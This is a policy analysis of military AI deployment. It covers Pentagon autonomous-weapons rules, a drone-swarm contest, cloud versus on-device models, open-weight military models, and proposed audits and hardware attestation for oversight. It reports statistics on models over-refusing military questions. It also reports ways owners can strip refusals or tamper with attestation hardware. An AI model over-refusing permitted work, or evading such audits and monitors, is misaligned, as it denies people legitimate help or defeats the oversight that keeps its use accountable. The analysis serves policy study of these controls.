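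The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires rigorous testing and says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this does not require manual control of the weapon. An officer can meet the requirement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that officials and experts often cite a "human in the loop" requirement that the directive does not contain.

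A Pentagon directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. It exempts some defensive weapons that people supervise, such as ship guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, though the law now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress.

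The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably does not cover a model that drafts a target list for an officer to read. It might cover the same model if the list went straight to armed drones, because the model would then be performing part of the weapon's function.

These rules may soon change. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that Hegseth's January AI memorandum had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. That was probably premature, since the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy in late March and in April.

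### The $100 million contest

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest for software to direct groups of drones, with up to $100 million in awards. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, ran it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) called for an "orchestrator" that would turn a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for machines. Companies had to complete each round of development to reach the next.

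Most military drones need at least one trained person to steer them through all but the simplest tasks, according to Breaking Defense (2026). An orchestrator would let one service member without special training command a group. The drones could come from different makers and operate on land, at sea or in the air, according to Defense One (2026).

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group, wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. He also said the human, as the "ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why.

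Bloomberg reported most of what is known about the AI developers' part in the contest, relying largely on unnamed people:

- **OpenAI** partnered with two defence technology companies that the Pentagon had selected to compete. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), two people said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. They said it would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority.
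- **SpaceX and xAI** were among the small group of companies selected, according to Daily Tribune's *Swarm wars* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. The Decoder reported that xAI was working across the full project, unlike OpenAI.
- **Google** submitted a successful proposal but told the government on 11 February that it was leaving. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", The Next Web reported.
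- **Anthropic** submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its two limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

Anthropic's entry did not necessarily contradict its stand against autonomous weapons, because the company had never objected to drones themselves. Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help make them more reliable. A swarm whose operator selects every target could fall within Anthropic's limits.

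The description of OpenAI's role is reassuring if accurate, but the two people were describing a plan, two weeks before OpenAI signed its classified agreement. A translator's influence on an attack also depends on the commander's order. The software only has to convert "left" into a direction, but if the order is "stop the column before it reaches the bridge, and stay away from the village", some piece of software has to work out which vehicles belong to the column and how many drones to send.

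A partner's planning software could make those choices, while OpenAI's model only translates the order into a form the software can read. But if the model misinterprets "the column", the drones could still go to the wrong vehicles. This kind of interpretation matters more if commanders describe effects instead of movements, as Donovan wants.

The contest was supposed to last six months but had not finished by late November. The Pentagon announced on 19 November that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results at the end, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Those results may show what the language models did in the trials.

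The Pentagon's interest in swarms goes well beyond this contest. Its fiscal 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, The Next Web reported. It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### "Less a wall and more of a gradient"

Anthropic had a chance to settle its dispute over autonomous weapons by accepting cloud-only hosting. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, citing one source familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed a promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons. Under this arrangement, Claude might synthesise intelligence before an operation but would not decide to kill.

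Cloud-only hosting did not satisfy Anthropic, which reasoned that the boundary between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient", in The Atlantic's words. Drones can belong to a mesh network, in which devices relay data to one another, and a cloud data centre can be part of that network. The drones can keep working without the data centre, but the military will want to keep them connected to the most powerful models for as long as it can. The talks eventually collapsed over a different issue, the analysis of bulk data about Americans.

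To illustrate what Anthropic meant, suppose an officer sends 20 armed drones to destroy rocket launchers in a valley ten kilometres away. A few scout drones are already flying over the valley.

| Step | What the software does | Time available | Where the model can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Picks out vehicles in the scouts' video | A fraction of a second per frame | On the drone, though a distant model can study saved images |
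| Target list | Compares sightings with intelligence reports and ranks the launchers | Minutes or hours | In a data centre |
| Assignment | Matches each drone to a launcher | Seconds or minutes | In a data centre or on a field computer |
| Approach | Avoids obstacles and follows a launcher that moves | A fraction of a second | On the drone |
| Release | Confirms the target and strikes, or breaks off | About a second | On the drone, though a person can approve the attack earlier |

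The drones in this example need a fast model on board, but it can be small and specialised. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, drones like those flying in Ukraine often do only target recognition on board and everything else in the cloud. A vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, makes split-second judgments about whether something is a target.

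A frontier model in a data centre could write the target list for a drone swarm. If an officer checks the list and selects each launcher, the drones are semi-autonomous. If the software sends the list straight to the drones, the system is autonomous, because it selects and attacks targets without further human input. The model runs on the same servers and does the same work in both cases, so keeping it in the cloud does not ensure that an officer approves the targets.

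### How far a drone flies while it waits

Delay makes the cloud unsuitable for some of these steps. A drone might communicate with a data centre through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres up. The question and the answer each travel up to the satellite and back down, about 143,000 kilometres in all, which takes a radio signal 0.48 seconds. Equipment and ground networks can bring the total to about 0.6 seconds, during which a drone flying at 30 metres a second travels about 18 metres.

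- Distance flown during the satellite round trip: 30 × 0.6 = 18 metres
- Distance flown during one second of model output: 30 × 1 = 30 metres
- Total before the drone receives its answer: 48 metres

A drone flying at 30 metres per second would hit a wall 40 metres ahead before a cloud model's advice on avoiding it arrived. A satellite in low orbit could cut the round trip to perhaps 0.05 seconds, or 1.5 metres of flight, but the drone would still travel 30 metres in the second the model took to write its answer. Steering requires many corrections every second, so the drone has to make them itself.

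A delay matters far less when the model is choosing targets. Suppose the model takes two minutes to rank the launchers in the valley. Drones that have not taken off lose only time, while those already circling overhead use two minutes of battery. A launcher driving at 15 metres a second could be 1.8 kilometres away by then, but a scout can follow it and send the new position. Even if that position is 1.6 seconds out of date when an attacking drone receives it, the launcher will have moved only 24 metres, and the drone's own vision model can probably find it.

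Cloud hosting hinders steering far more than choosing targets, because target selection is one of the steps least affected by delay. This is a serious problem for OpenAI's argument, since the directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target.

### When the link fails

Horowitz makes the best case for OpenAI's side. He told Schneider that he was "reasonably sympathetic" to the distinction between cloud and edge, because effective autonomous weapons generally will not have data links. He said a model that works only through the cloud could plan operations but could not control a weapon that must operate without a connection.

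In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the links between Ukrainian pilots and their drones so often that some Ukrainian weapons can now fly the last kilometre on their own. But this autonomy may cover only a small part of the flight. At 30 metres a second, a ten-kilometre flight takes about five and a half minutes, and the last kilometre takes 33 seconds. If the jamming starts in the last kilometre, the drone has a connection for the first 90% of the flight, and a model in the cloud could have chosen its target before take-off.

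Horowitz's point is strongest for a drone that has to search for targets deep inside a jammed area. He described a weapon that flies to an area and checks one image after another until it recognises a Russian tank. If the link is down the whole time, only the software on board can choose the target. Anthropic's account is more accurate for a drone that stays connected until its final approach. Armed forces will want drones that can use a powerful remote model while the link lasts and a simpler onboard one after it fails.

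Some weapons don't depend on a radio link. Interceptor missiles at a fixed base could receive instructions from a data centre by cable, which is much harder to jam. Emil Michael told Pirate Wires that missile defence would need automation, and that AI might distinguish a warhead from a decoy or choose which weapon to use against it. He said that Anthropic was amenable to this. A general-purpose language model would probably be too slow for much of the work, since a warhead can travel seven kilometres during one second of the model's output. But moving the same model to the edge would not remove that obstacle, because the problem would be the model's speed. The claim that such a weapon "would require edge deployment" is therefore too strong.

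### What the cloud still offers

Keeping the weights off weapons has benefits. An enemy who captures a drone does not get a copy of a frontier model, and a unit in the field cannot retrain the model to drop its refusals. The model also cannot keep selecting new targets after the drone loses its connection.

The cloud-only restriction may not have limited the Pentagon much so far. Horowitz thinks that large language models are not ready for use inside autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon was not asking Anthropic to put them there. In April the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use any frontier model within such weapons. OpenAI may therefore have ruled out a use the Pentagon did not yet want. The restriction will matter more as models small enough for field hardware improve.

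A cloud service also gives whoever runs it several ways to limit a swarm:

The service can stop answering, which prevents the model from choosing more targets, but drones that already have their instructions may continue. In the valley example, someone would have about five and a half minutes after launch to notice a problem, decide what to do and reach the drones while they still had a connection. A rule built into the software would be much more useful. For example, the service could refuse to send a target to an armed drone until it received an officer's approval for that target.

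A data centre can log every assignment that passes through it, including when the model proposed a target and, if the approval goes through the same system, when an officer accepted it. A log showing 20 approvals in 20 seconds would be good evidence that nobody was checking the targets. A drone that chooses its own targets may carry the only record of its choices and destroy that record on impact.

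The service could throttle its output, releasing one target a minute to give the officer a minute to consider each launcher. Attacking 20 launchers would then take at least 20 minutes, and a commander could fairly object that some would fire their rockets and leave in that time.

The developer can use these controls only if it runs the service or has an agreement with whoever does. Anthropic had no such power over Claude Gov. An officer's approval would also have to appear in the data that passes through the service.

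### Which uses remain open

A cloud-only rule, if OpenAI and the Pentagon keep to it, would exclude any weapon that carries an OpenAI model on board, such as a drone that uses the model to search for targets after losing contact, or a missile that uses it to recognise a target in the last seconds of flight. The rule would not forbid steering a fast drone from the cloud, but the delay in communication makes a cloud model a poor choice for that.

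The cloud-only rule would still let a model do most of the planning. A model in the cloud could turn a commander's order into instructions, write a target list, match drones to targets and plan their routes. It could also help engineers write a drone's targeting software or label the images used to train its vision model. The drone would then carry no OpenAI weights, but OpenAI's technology would have shaped how it recognises a target.

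Some of the greatest risks may come from planning tools that leave the final decision to a person. CEPA, a policy institute, notes that computers can shape the options human operators see even when they do not make the final choice. AI can also add more possible targets while leaving less time to review each one. Horowitz is less worried about a rogue swarm than about senior leaders who place too much trust in recommendations from systems such as Maven. Those systems can run in a data centre, so cloud-only hosting does not limit them.

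A contract could close much of the gap for armed drones by requiring an officer to select each target before the software sends it to a weapon. But OpenAI's published weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from control, so the clause might not stop a cloud model from sending targets directly to a swarm.

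## Models that run without a connection

A model on the user's own machine keeps working when the link to a data centre fails, and the US military expects links to fail in a war with a capable enemy. Ukraine's experience of Russian electronic warfare suggests that such an enemy would attack cloud systems first, according to Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026). The data centres themselves are also targets, and Iran has already targeted an AWS facility in Bahrain, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026).

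A submarine or patrol that is hiding has to keep its radio off even when a link is available, because an enemy can trace the signal. Surface ships also lose contact when they are not hiding. Rear Admiral Stephen Donald of the US 10th Fleet asked industry for a "virtual cloud" because he did not always have the real one at sea, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Marines race for better at-sea connectivity using clouds* (2023).

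Distance and limited bandwidth add to the problem in the Pacific. The US command there has its headquarters in Hawaii, 9,000 miles from its second-largest data centre. Bala Selvam, the technology chief of Special Operations Command Pacific, considers that too far to move data efficiently even with low-orbit satellites, according to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026). Limited bandwidth is a good reason to analyse images on a ship but a weak reason to run a chatbot there. Over a link that carries one megabit a second, a gigabyte of drone imagery takes more than two hours to send, while a 2,000-word question takes about a tenth of a second.

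The military also fears depending on a distant supplier. Emil Michael said that Anthropic's question after the Caracas raid was "a whoa moment" for Pentagon leaders, who realized they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". US allies also worry about losing access. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic closed off access to its strongest models when the Trump administration threatened to bar foreign nationals from them. A copy on the customer's own hardware would have kept running.

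### Programmes and trials

In December 2025, the Army's account of its progress began, "There are no algorithms in foxholes – yet" (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). Several trials have since been run to change that.

Selvam and AWS are planning computing clusters sized for a battalion of a few thousand troops, in place of clusters sized for a division of 20,000 or more. The Marines' Project Dynamis is evaluating software from the company Ditto that joins radios, phones and drones into a local network, so that AI tools can keep running without the cloud. According to iHLS, the contractor GDIT has used Google Distributed Cloud to put AI models on rugged portable machines that work while disconnected, and tested the approach in a US Air Force exercise. Some uses are benign. A presentation published by MHSRS, a military medical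 research conference, describes a chatbot for treating combat casualties that runs on a laptop with no internet connection.

These projects mostly add to the cloud rather than replace it. Joshua Hobgood, who leads AWS's AI sales to armed forces, said the designers of the Pacific project initially assumed that troops would stay connected until a conflict began and that most of the AI work would happen in AWS's cloud. The designers later found that smaller models could do more of the work than expected. Under this division of labour, cloud safeguards would operate in peacetime but disappear when fighting starts, which is awkward for a developer that relies on them.

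### What fits on a laptop

A model's size largely determines where it can run. Developers often compress each parameter (weight) to 4 bits, or half a byte, so a model compressed this way needs about half a gigabyte of memory per billion parameters.

| Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Smallest likely hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 20 × 4 ÷ 8 = 10 GB | A good laptop |
| 120 billion | 120 × 4 ÷ 8 = 60 GB | One server chip with 80 GB of memory |
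| 1 trillion | 1,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 GB | A server with eight such chips, mounted in a rack |

A running model needs some memory for the conversation in addition to its weights. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, runs within 16 GB, and the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single 80 GB chip, according to Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b*. An eight-chip server can draw around ten kilowatts, which is more than an infantry patrol can supply but feasible for a warship or a headquarters.

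Laptops are becoming able to run larger models. In November 2026 Edge0 (2026) released a 145-billion-parameter model that runs on a compatible laptop with a peak memory of 29 GB and writes more than 80 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At 4 bits per weight, the model would need about 73 GB. Fitting all of it into 29 GB would leave only 1.6 bits per weight, so Edge0 must either compress the model much further or keep only part of it in memory at any moment.

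The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and concluded that both kinds can handle tasks that take less than eight hours.

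Ergo is probably the more relevant comparison for the Pentagon, which says it wants an "American technology stack". American open models were much weaker until recently. In October, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) said that without new models from Meta and Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. But all these comparisons use the best open models of any size, and a model that fits on an ordinary laptop will usually be weaker.

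### OpenAI's model on someone else's laptop

OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, announcing them in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). Users run the models on hardware they control or through other hosting companies. OpenAI does not offer them through its own API, so it has no traffic to monitor. Three months later, WIRED reported that the US military and its contractors were very interested in these models for secure, offline and customisable systems, according to CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025).

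EdgeRunner AI, a startup founded by veterans, had already built a military model from the smaller one. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-20b further on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. They then compared it with GPT-5, one of the leading cloud models at the time, on four tests covering infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. They ran each test at three settings for how long the models reason, which gave 12 comparisons. EdgeRunner's model did significantly better in three and significantly worse in two, and the other seven showed no significant difference.

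This is an impressive result for a model that fits on a laptop, but "no significant difference" can mean that a test was too small to detect one. The cyber test had only 142 questions. At the medium setting, EdgeRunner's model made about 39% more errors than GPT-5 on that test, yet the difference was not statistically significant. In battlefield medicine at the high setting, it did clearly worse, with about 70% more errors than GPT-5. The tests also compare a model's answers with official military sources, which is a very different task from planning an operation. FitzGerald and colleagues accept that small models may be weaker overall.

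EdgeRunner has since found several military customers:

- The Navy authorised its software to handle Secret data at Impact Level 6, including on ships with no connection, according to EdgeRunner AI's *U.S. Navy Awards EdgeRunner IL6 Authority to Operate*.
- Its chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, said special operations forces were using it on an overseas deployment, according to Fox Business' *Former Army officer develops offline AI for military use*.
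- It is working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships, and with Lockheed Martin on an Army command system, according to Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026).

It also has competitors. Smack Technologies, co-founded by a former Marine special operator, raised $32 million and is developing one set of products for remote battlefields. In May 2026, Legion Intelligence showed Centurion III, a very small edge system, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026).

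EdgeRunner's work exposes a gap in OpenAI's cloud-only promise. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, wrote that a cloud API ensures that its models cannot be "integrated directly into weapons systems, sensors, or other operational hardware". That may be true of the models OpenAI supplies under its Pentagon contract. But anyone can download gpt-oss and install it on such hardware, and EdgeRunner's system already runs models on laptops and phones. No public source shows an OpenAI open-weight model inside a weapon, but OpenAI's agreement to supply other models through the cloud would probably not prevent a contractor from building one in.

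### Nvidia and Reflection

Of the companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements, Nvidia and Reflection AI focus most clearly on open-weight models. Palantir, whose platform brought Claude onto classified networks, will use Nvidia's Nemotron models to build custom models for US agencies in air-gapped systems, according to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. The agencies can train the models on their own data, run them on their own hardware and keep full ownership of the resulting weights.

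Reflection had no public frontier model when it signed. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that it had promised the Department of Energy models that the department could customise, and it was still training them in June. It announced its first model, Beam, in October, but Meta released the weights of a stronger model before Reflection released Beam's, Lambert noted. The Pentagon may have wanted an American supplier of open models badly enough to sign with one before seeing a finished product.

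These suppliers have published very little about limits on use, and what they have published mostly leaves the decision to the customer.

| Supplier | Published limits |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | A permissive licence, subject to a short usage policy |
| Nvidia, for Nemotron | None in the announcement with Palantir; a separate moderation model is available |
| Reflection | "Lawful operational use", in the Pentagon's announcement |
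| EdgeRunner | Agents need the operator's permission to choose their own strategy, and their work is open to audit |

OpenAI lets users modify and redistribute gpt-oss, including commercially, as long as they follow its usage policy. *OpenAI GPT OSS* (2025), a description of the release, calls that policy "minimal" and says it gives users control over how they deploy the models. Nvidia says its moderation model, Nemotron Safety Guard, detects harmful content in 23 categories. Customers decide whether to run it, and a list of harms designed for general use may not suit military work.

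EdgeRunner's rules protect the operator from an AI that acts without permission, but they do nothing about an operator who gives it a forbidden task. The company regards refusals mainly as a defect, and has evidence that they are a nuisance. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), which Saltsman co-wrote, tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by Army and special forces veterans. The highest refusal rate was 98.2%. This is not the typical rate, although Defense One reported that well-known models reject military commands about 98% of the time. The paper recommends that closed military models aim for "zero refusals", which would remove the only safeguard that normally comes with the weights.

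### After the weights are delivered

Once a customer has the weights, the developer can see only what the customer chooses to share, though this can be a lot. The Army's AI centre and EdgeRunner analysed 1.4 million conversations (17.7 million messages) with CamoGPT, an earlier military chatbot. They used these to build EdgeRunner-Camo, an offline model that made up to 37% fewer errors on key military tasks, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026). The conversations gave a far fuller view of use than Anthropic could get of Claude Gov in a cloud. But the Army took part to get a better model, and the team first removed personal information and questions unrelated to the military. A customer hiding a forbidden use would not hand over those conversations. EdgeRunner's software can also log and export sessions, so the device may hold a record that an inspector could read.

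Trained refusals and a classifier on the same machine can still block requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove the refusals and turn the classifier off.

The developer can offer a new version, but a disconnected unit may be slow to receive it. At one megabit a second, a 10 GB model takes about 22 hours to download and a 500 GB model about 46 days, so a ship would probably wait to collect it on a disk in port. The customer can also change the model without asking the developer. Nvidia promotes this as an advantage of its Nemotron models, which agencies can keep improving with new data from their own work. After several such updates, Nvidia's tests of the original would be a poor guide to how the agency's version behaves.

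A developer has almost no way except the law to withdraw a model that runs without a connection. If a military unit broke the gpt-oss usage policy, OpenAI would have to learn of the breach before it could declare the licence void, and the unit's copy would still run afterwards. If OpenAI then sued the federal government for copyright infringement, US law would generally limit its claim to money, and courts have not settled whether copyright covers a model's weights.

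### Do strict limits drive users offline?

A developer can defend looser limits on its cloud service by arguing that strict limits may push users to offline models. If the cloud service blocks requests to compile files on Americans, an analyst may use an open-weight model that nobody outside the unit monitors. The surveillance then goes ahead, and the developer has no chance to notice it. The usual reply is that offline models are too weak for the most worrying work, so limits on the best cloud models still prevent most of the harm.

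The history of offline models gives the substitution argument only modest support. The military wanted them well before its dispute with Anthropic. Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Dan Tadross, head of public sector at the AI company Scale AI, was suggesting a smaller model on a laptop for troops who could not radio back to a command post. EdgeRunner published its first results that October. After the dispute, Sherman Williams reported "strong pull signals" from special operations forces and the Pacific command. But he invests in companies that make such models, and his main selling point was reliability on poor networks. He said a model "85% as capable" that works on a bad network is better than GPT-5 in a data centre the user can't reach.

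When the Pentagon looked for a replacement for Claude, it tested closed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so Anthropic's limits seem to have moved most of the work to other cloud suppliers rather than to open models. The May agreements, which included Nvidia and Reflection, are better evidence of a switch to open models, because Michael wanted to avoid relying on one partner and deliberately included open-source providers. Still, having a backup supplier makes sense even when no developer sets strict limits.

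Refusing legitimate requests may drive away more users than banning certain uses does. A medic whose model will not answer a question about blast injuries has an immediate reason to install another. Reducing mistaken refusals would probably do more to keep users on a service that developers can monitor than dropping a ban on mass surveillance would, because most users would never notice that ban.

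The reply about weak models was fairly convincing in early 2026 but is much less so now. During the war in Iran, the Maven system with Claude suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations, according to a Washington Post report cited in Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). By Raschka's measure, Ergo in December matched the best closed models of early June, which was more than three months after the bombing began. An American open-weight model may therefore now be as capable as the version of Claude the military used in Iran, at least on general benchmarks, which do not measure target selection.

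Lack of data is a more lasting obstacle for a disconnected unit. Maven combined live information from satellites, surveillance and other intelligence, and the Pentagon's War Data Platform draws on about 4,000 sources. A laptop on a ship under radio silence has almost none of this data, however good its model is. An officer could use it to plan with the information on board, but not to search a whole theatre for targets.

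For surveillance, an agency can buy personal records in bulk, keep them on a disk and summarise them without a frontier model. Suppose a model writes a 200-token summary for each of 10,000 people at 80 tokens a second, roughly the speed Edge0 reports for its laptop model. That would take 10,000 × 200 ÷ 80 = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. Reading the records would add to this, but a few laptops could finish the job in days.

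Besides using a cloud model or a disconnected laptop, an agency can run an open-weight model in its own classified data centre, where it has live intelligence, bulk records and plenty of computing power, and where the developer has no role. Palantir's plans for Nemotron are close to this arrangement. The reply about weak offline models does not apply here, because the model is cut off only from its developer.

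The substitution argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that someone is monitoring the cloud model. Anthropic could not read Claude Gov's prompts, so an analyst who switched from Claude Gov to an open-weight model would not have escaped any monitoring by Anthropic. An analyst who switched from OpenAI's cloud model would escape more monitoring, if OpenAI's classifiers and cleared researchers work as the company describes.

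## Proposed checks that do not depend on the vendor

When a military unit runs an open-weight model in the government's own data centre, no developer monitors how it is used. Government auditors, evidence from the hardware and limits set by law could cover both that unit and units using OpenAI's or Google's models. These checks do not require a company to monitor a classified network, but someone in government still has to find forbidden uses and have the power to stop them.

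### Government auditors and the logs

An auditor needs a record of what users asked, but operators of secret chat systems often erase it at the end of a session. Storage limits do not justify this. If a prompt and its answer together take 10 kilobytes (about 1,500 words), a million exchanges a day take 10 gigabytes, and a year's worth fits on one hard drive.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require the Pentagon to keep some of these records. Autonomous weapons and military AI would have to store target selection data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions, in enough detail for someone to review an attack afterwards. But the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it concerns the use of force, so it might not require any record of an analyst compiling files on Americans.

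Several bodies could read the logs without a developer's help:

| Reader | What it can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Pentagon records, and contractors' documents by subpoena | The defense secretary can halt an inquiry into intelligence or operational plans, but must give Congress reasons |
| The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor | Agency records, if necessary by suing | Cannot sue for records of activities the president designates as foreign intelligence |
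| Armed services and intelligence committees | Documents and testimony by subpoena | The executive can resist for years, though Congress can also withhold money |
| A cleared outside auditor | Only what a contract or statute provides | The Pentagon would probably choose and pay it |

The inspector general is best placed to establish the purpose of a particular use. An inspector can ask for the warrant behind a search, the contract with the data broker and the analyst's orders, and can compare a target list with the record of the strike that followed. But inspectors general make recommendations, and the defense secretary decides whether to act on them. The president can also remove an inspector general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025.

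Auditors cannot read everything, and a random sample finds some kinds of misuse much better than others. Suppose users send 30 million prompts in a month and auditors read 10,000 of them:

- If a surveillance project accounts for 10,000 prompts, the sample will contain about three of them on average, and there is a 96% chance of at least one.
- If there are 300 isolated violations, the chance of finding even one is about 10%.

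Reading the prompts at two minutes each would take two people a month. That is little work for a good chance of catching a large surveillance project, provided the auditors recognise a prompt from the project and then pull the rest of that user's history. The audit is a poor way to catch a single unlawful strike, which it would find too late to prevent.

Congress has already ordered some checks that don't rely on logs. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The Pentagon must also set up a process for approving the uses of each model. But a "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting cell of 40 people with its own model could fall below the threshold. Basumallik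 and colleagues note that some of the most consequential systems may have few users.

The bills for fiscal 2027 would give Congress more information. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* calls for twice-yearly reports on which AI systems and uses the Pentagon had reviewed, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. The draft covers software that recommends targets as well as the weapons themselves, which is an improvement on the current directive. But if a unit never submitted its use for review, that use would not appear in the reports.

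Kelly's bill would also create a central repository of AI incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting, with classified briefings to Congress twice a year. Staff would have to report cases where a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. This should help the military find faults, but it is much less useful against deliberate misuse, because a model that works as instructed in a forbidden surveillance project has not malfunctioned and there would be no incident to report.

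### Evidence from the hardware

Inspectors also need to know that nobody has edited the log and that the model they tested is the one in use. Hardware attestation can help. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to alter, and the processor can sign a statement of what software is running there.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and colleagues, 2025) proposed running safety tests of AI models inside a trusted execution environment, which is isolated from the rest of the computer. The model's owner and the auditor each supply their material without revealing it to the other. Users can later verify that the model answering them is one that passed. The prototype used Meta's Llama 3.1.

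On a classified network, a similar scheme could work as follows, with a tamper-evident log added in the last two steps:

1. An auditor tests a model together with its filters, then computes a hash of the whole package. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight or setting.
2. The Pentagon loads the package into the sealed area, and the processor computes the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
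3. The auditor sends the processor a random number. The processor signs that number and the fingerprint with a secret key tied to the chip. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old reply as a new one.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. If they match, the tested model and filters are running on that machine.
5. A logging program in the sealed area records each exchange. It computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it, so deleting or editing one entry changes every fingerprint after it.
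6. Each month the processor signs and releases the latest fingerprint with a few totals, such as 2,000,000 prompts and 1,400 refusals.

The auditor outside the network would learn how much people used the model and how often its filters stopped them, but nothing about what they asked. An inspector who later opened the full log could recompute the chain and check that it ended in the fingerprint the auditor already held. The monthly statement is short enough to copy by hand, so an air gap is not a major obstacle. The Pentagon might still object to releasing the statement, because a sudden jump in use could reveal an operation.

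This scheme could help settle some disputes over vendor safeguards. It could show whether OpenAI's classifier was switched on, and when the government had Google's filters adjusted. It could also expose a unit that had retrained a model to drop its refusals, as long as the unit ran the altered copy on a machine the auditor was checking. It could not show that the unit had no other copy elsewhere, so it would not have let Anthropic confirm the deletion of Claude.

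Above all, attestation cannot show a user's purpose. Suppose one office summarises the records of 10,000 people to process their applications for security clearances, and another summarises the records of 10,000 people who attended a protest. Both could use the approved model with every filter on and identically worded prompts, and both would report 10,000 prompts. The inspector general would have to find out where the names came from.

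The hardware is also less secure against its owner. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from server processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which the Pentagon has. Few units would go to such trouble to deceive an auditor, but a scheme meant to constrain a computer's owner should not assume that the owner won't tamper with it.

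Attestation could stop a use of a model if someone encrypted the model's weights and released the key only to a machine running the approved filters. Whoever held the key could then refuse to renew it. The Pentagon would have less reason to object if a government office, rather than a company, held the key.

### What the 2026 bills would forbid

Congress could also write the limits into law, mainly through the annual defence authorisation act. Liang reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. The full House had passed its own by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers were then reconciling their texts. The bill was still in dispute on 12 November, when Democrats were trying to remove a measure on technology cooperation with Israel, according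 to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that it had become law.

| Bill | Main limits on AI | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
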